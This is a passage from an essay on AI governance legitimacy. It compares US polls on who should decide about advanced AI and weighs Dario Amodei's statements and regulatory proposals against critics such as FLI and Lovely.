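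A month later, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* said that decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society require "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". This is better than the 2023 sentence because it covers all of these cases, including Meta's release of Llama 2 and Trump's threat. Like Marcus, it objects to deciding alone. It leaves open how anyone would establish that democratic support exists.

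### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls come closest to answering this question so far. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for FLI, polled 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Under the heading "Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI", international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations took the top three places, and the companies developing AI came fourth. None of the four is an elected body. The respondents seem to have agreed with FLI about tech leaders without wanting politicians to replace them. However, the 15 percent who knew least about what AI can already do put the companies first.

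Balara (2025), *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters with a rather different result. Asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The industry came first only because the poll split government into three answers, which together drew 61 percent. The published answers include no scientific body, the favorite in FLI's poll, so the options offered probably explain much of the difference.

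Most other polls ask what should happen and not who should decide it:

| Sponsor | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FLI, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | 73% support "slow, heavily regulated" development; 64% would delay superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or never build it |
| FLI, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters, shown pairs of opposing statements | more than eight in ten back human oversight of AI |
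| AI Policy Institute (AIPI), 2026 | 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels | a majority prefer safety measures to a ban or to laissez-faire |

The first two rows come from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and *New Poll* (2026), and the third from AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). The February result has little bearing on this dispute, because a chief executive, a senator and a regulator are all human. Austin cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86 percent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". If that figure is about right, Trump was elected but did not have the public's approval when he threatened companies for slowing down.

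### Amodei's answer

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded FLI's point about himself. In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He had said he favored regulation partly because he was uncomfortable with "a few companies" and "a few people" making these decisions. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* notes that Congress had at the time passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety.

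*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes other interviews in which Amodei gives his reasons for not simply handing the decisions to elected bodies. In February 2026 he suggested that representative governments might one day have input into the constitution of Claude, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants its model to have. He said he would not do this yet "because the legislative process is so slow". In September a CBS interviewer asked whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", since a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He had in mind oversight or joint governance by elected governments, and thought it would take years.

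The worry about abuse is much the same as Bengio's, and it is a good reason not to treat one government's election as sufficient. Slowness is a worse reason, because any delay leaves the decisions with the companies already building the technology. That reason is also hard to reconcile with what Amodei wrote on 25 November, when he denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". Neither reason rules out ever putting AI to a vote.

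Lovely mainly objects that a legitimate process would start with whether to build a general substitute for human labor at all, and that Amodei has already made that choice for everyone else. He doubts that any public would vote to build one. FLI's own poll only partly supports him. Just 17 percent of respondents said that AI as capable as human experts should never be developed, and 30 percent said so of superhuman AI. Another 40 percent would halt expert-level AI until developers show it is safe and controllable. Voters in a referendum might well give a conditional yes, depending on what the conditions were and who checked them.

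In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls for legislation requiring the leading labs to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. FLI's letter called for the government to step in only if the labs did not stop by themselves, whereas this plan would give it a standing veto. But the labs would still choose what to build, and Amodei opposes a general pause, so the plan does not meet Lovely's objection. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), which is the same danger National Review had seen in FLI's proposed regulators. Congress would have to pass the plan before it bound the labs, while FLI's first step in 2023 did not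 require legislation.
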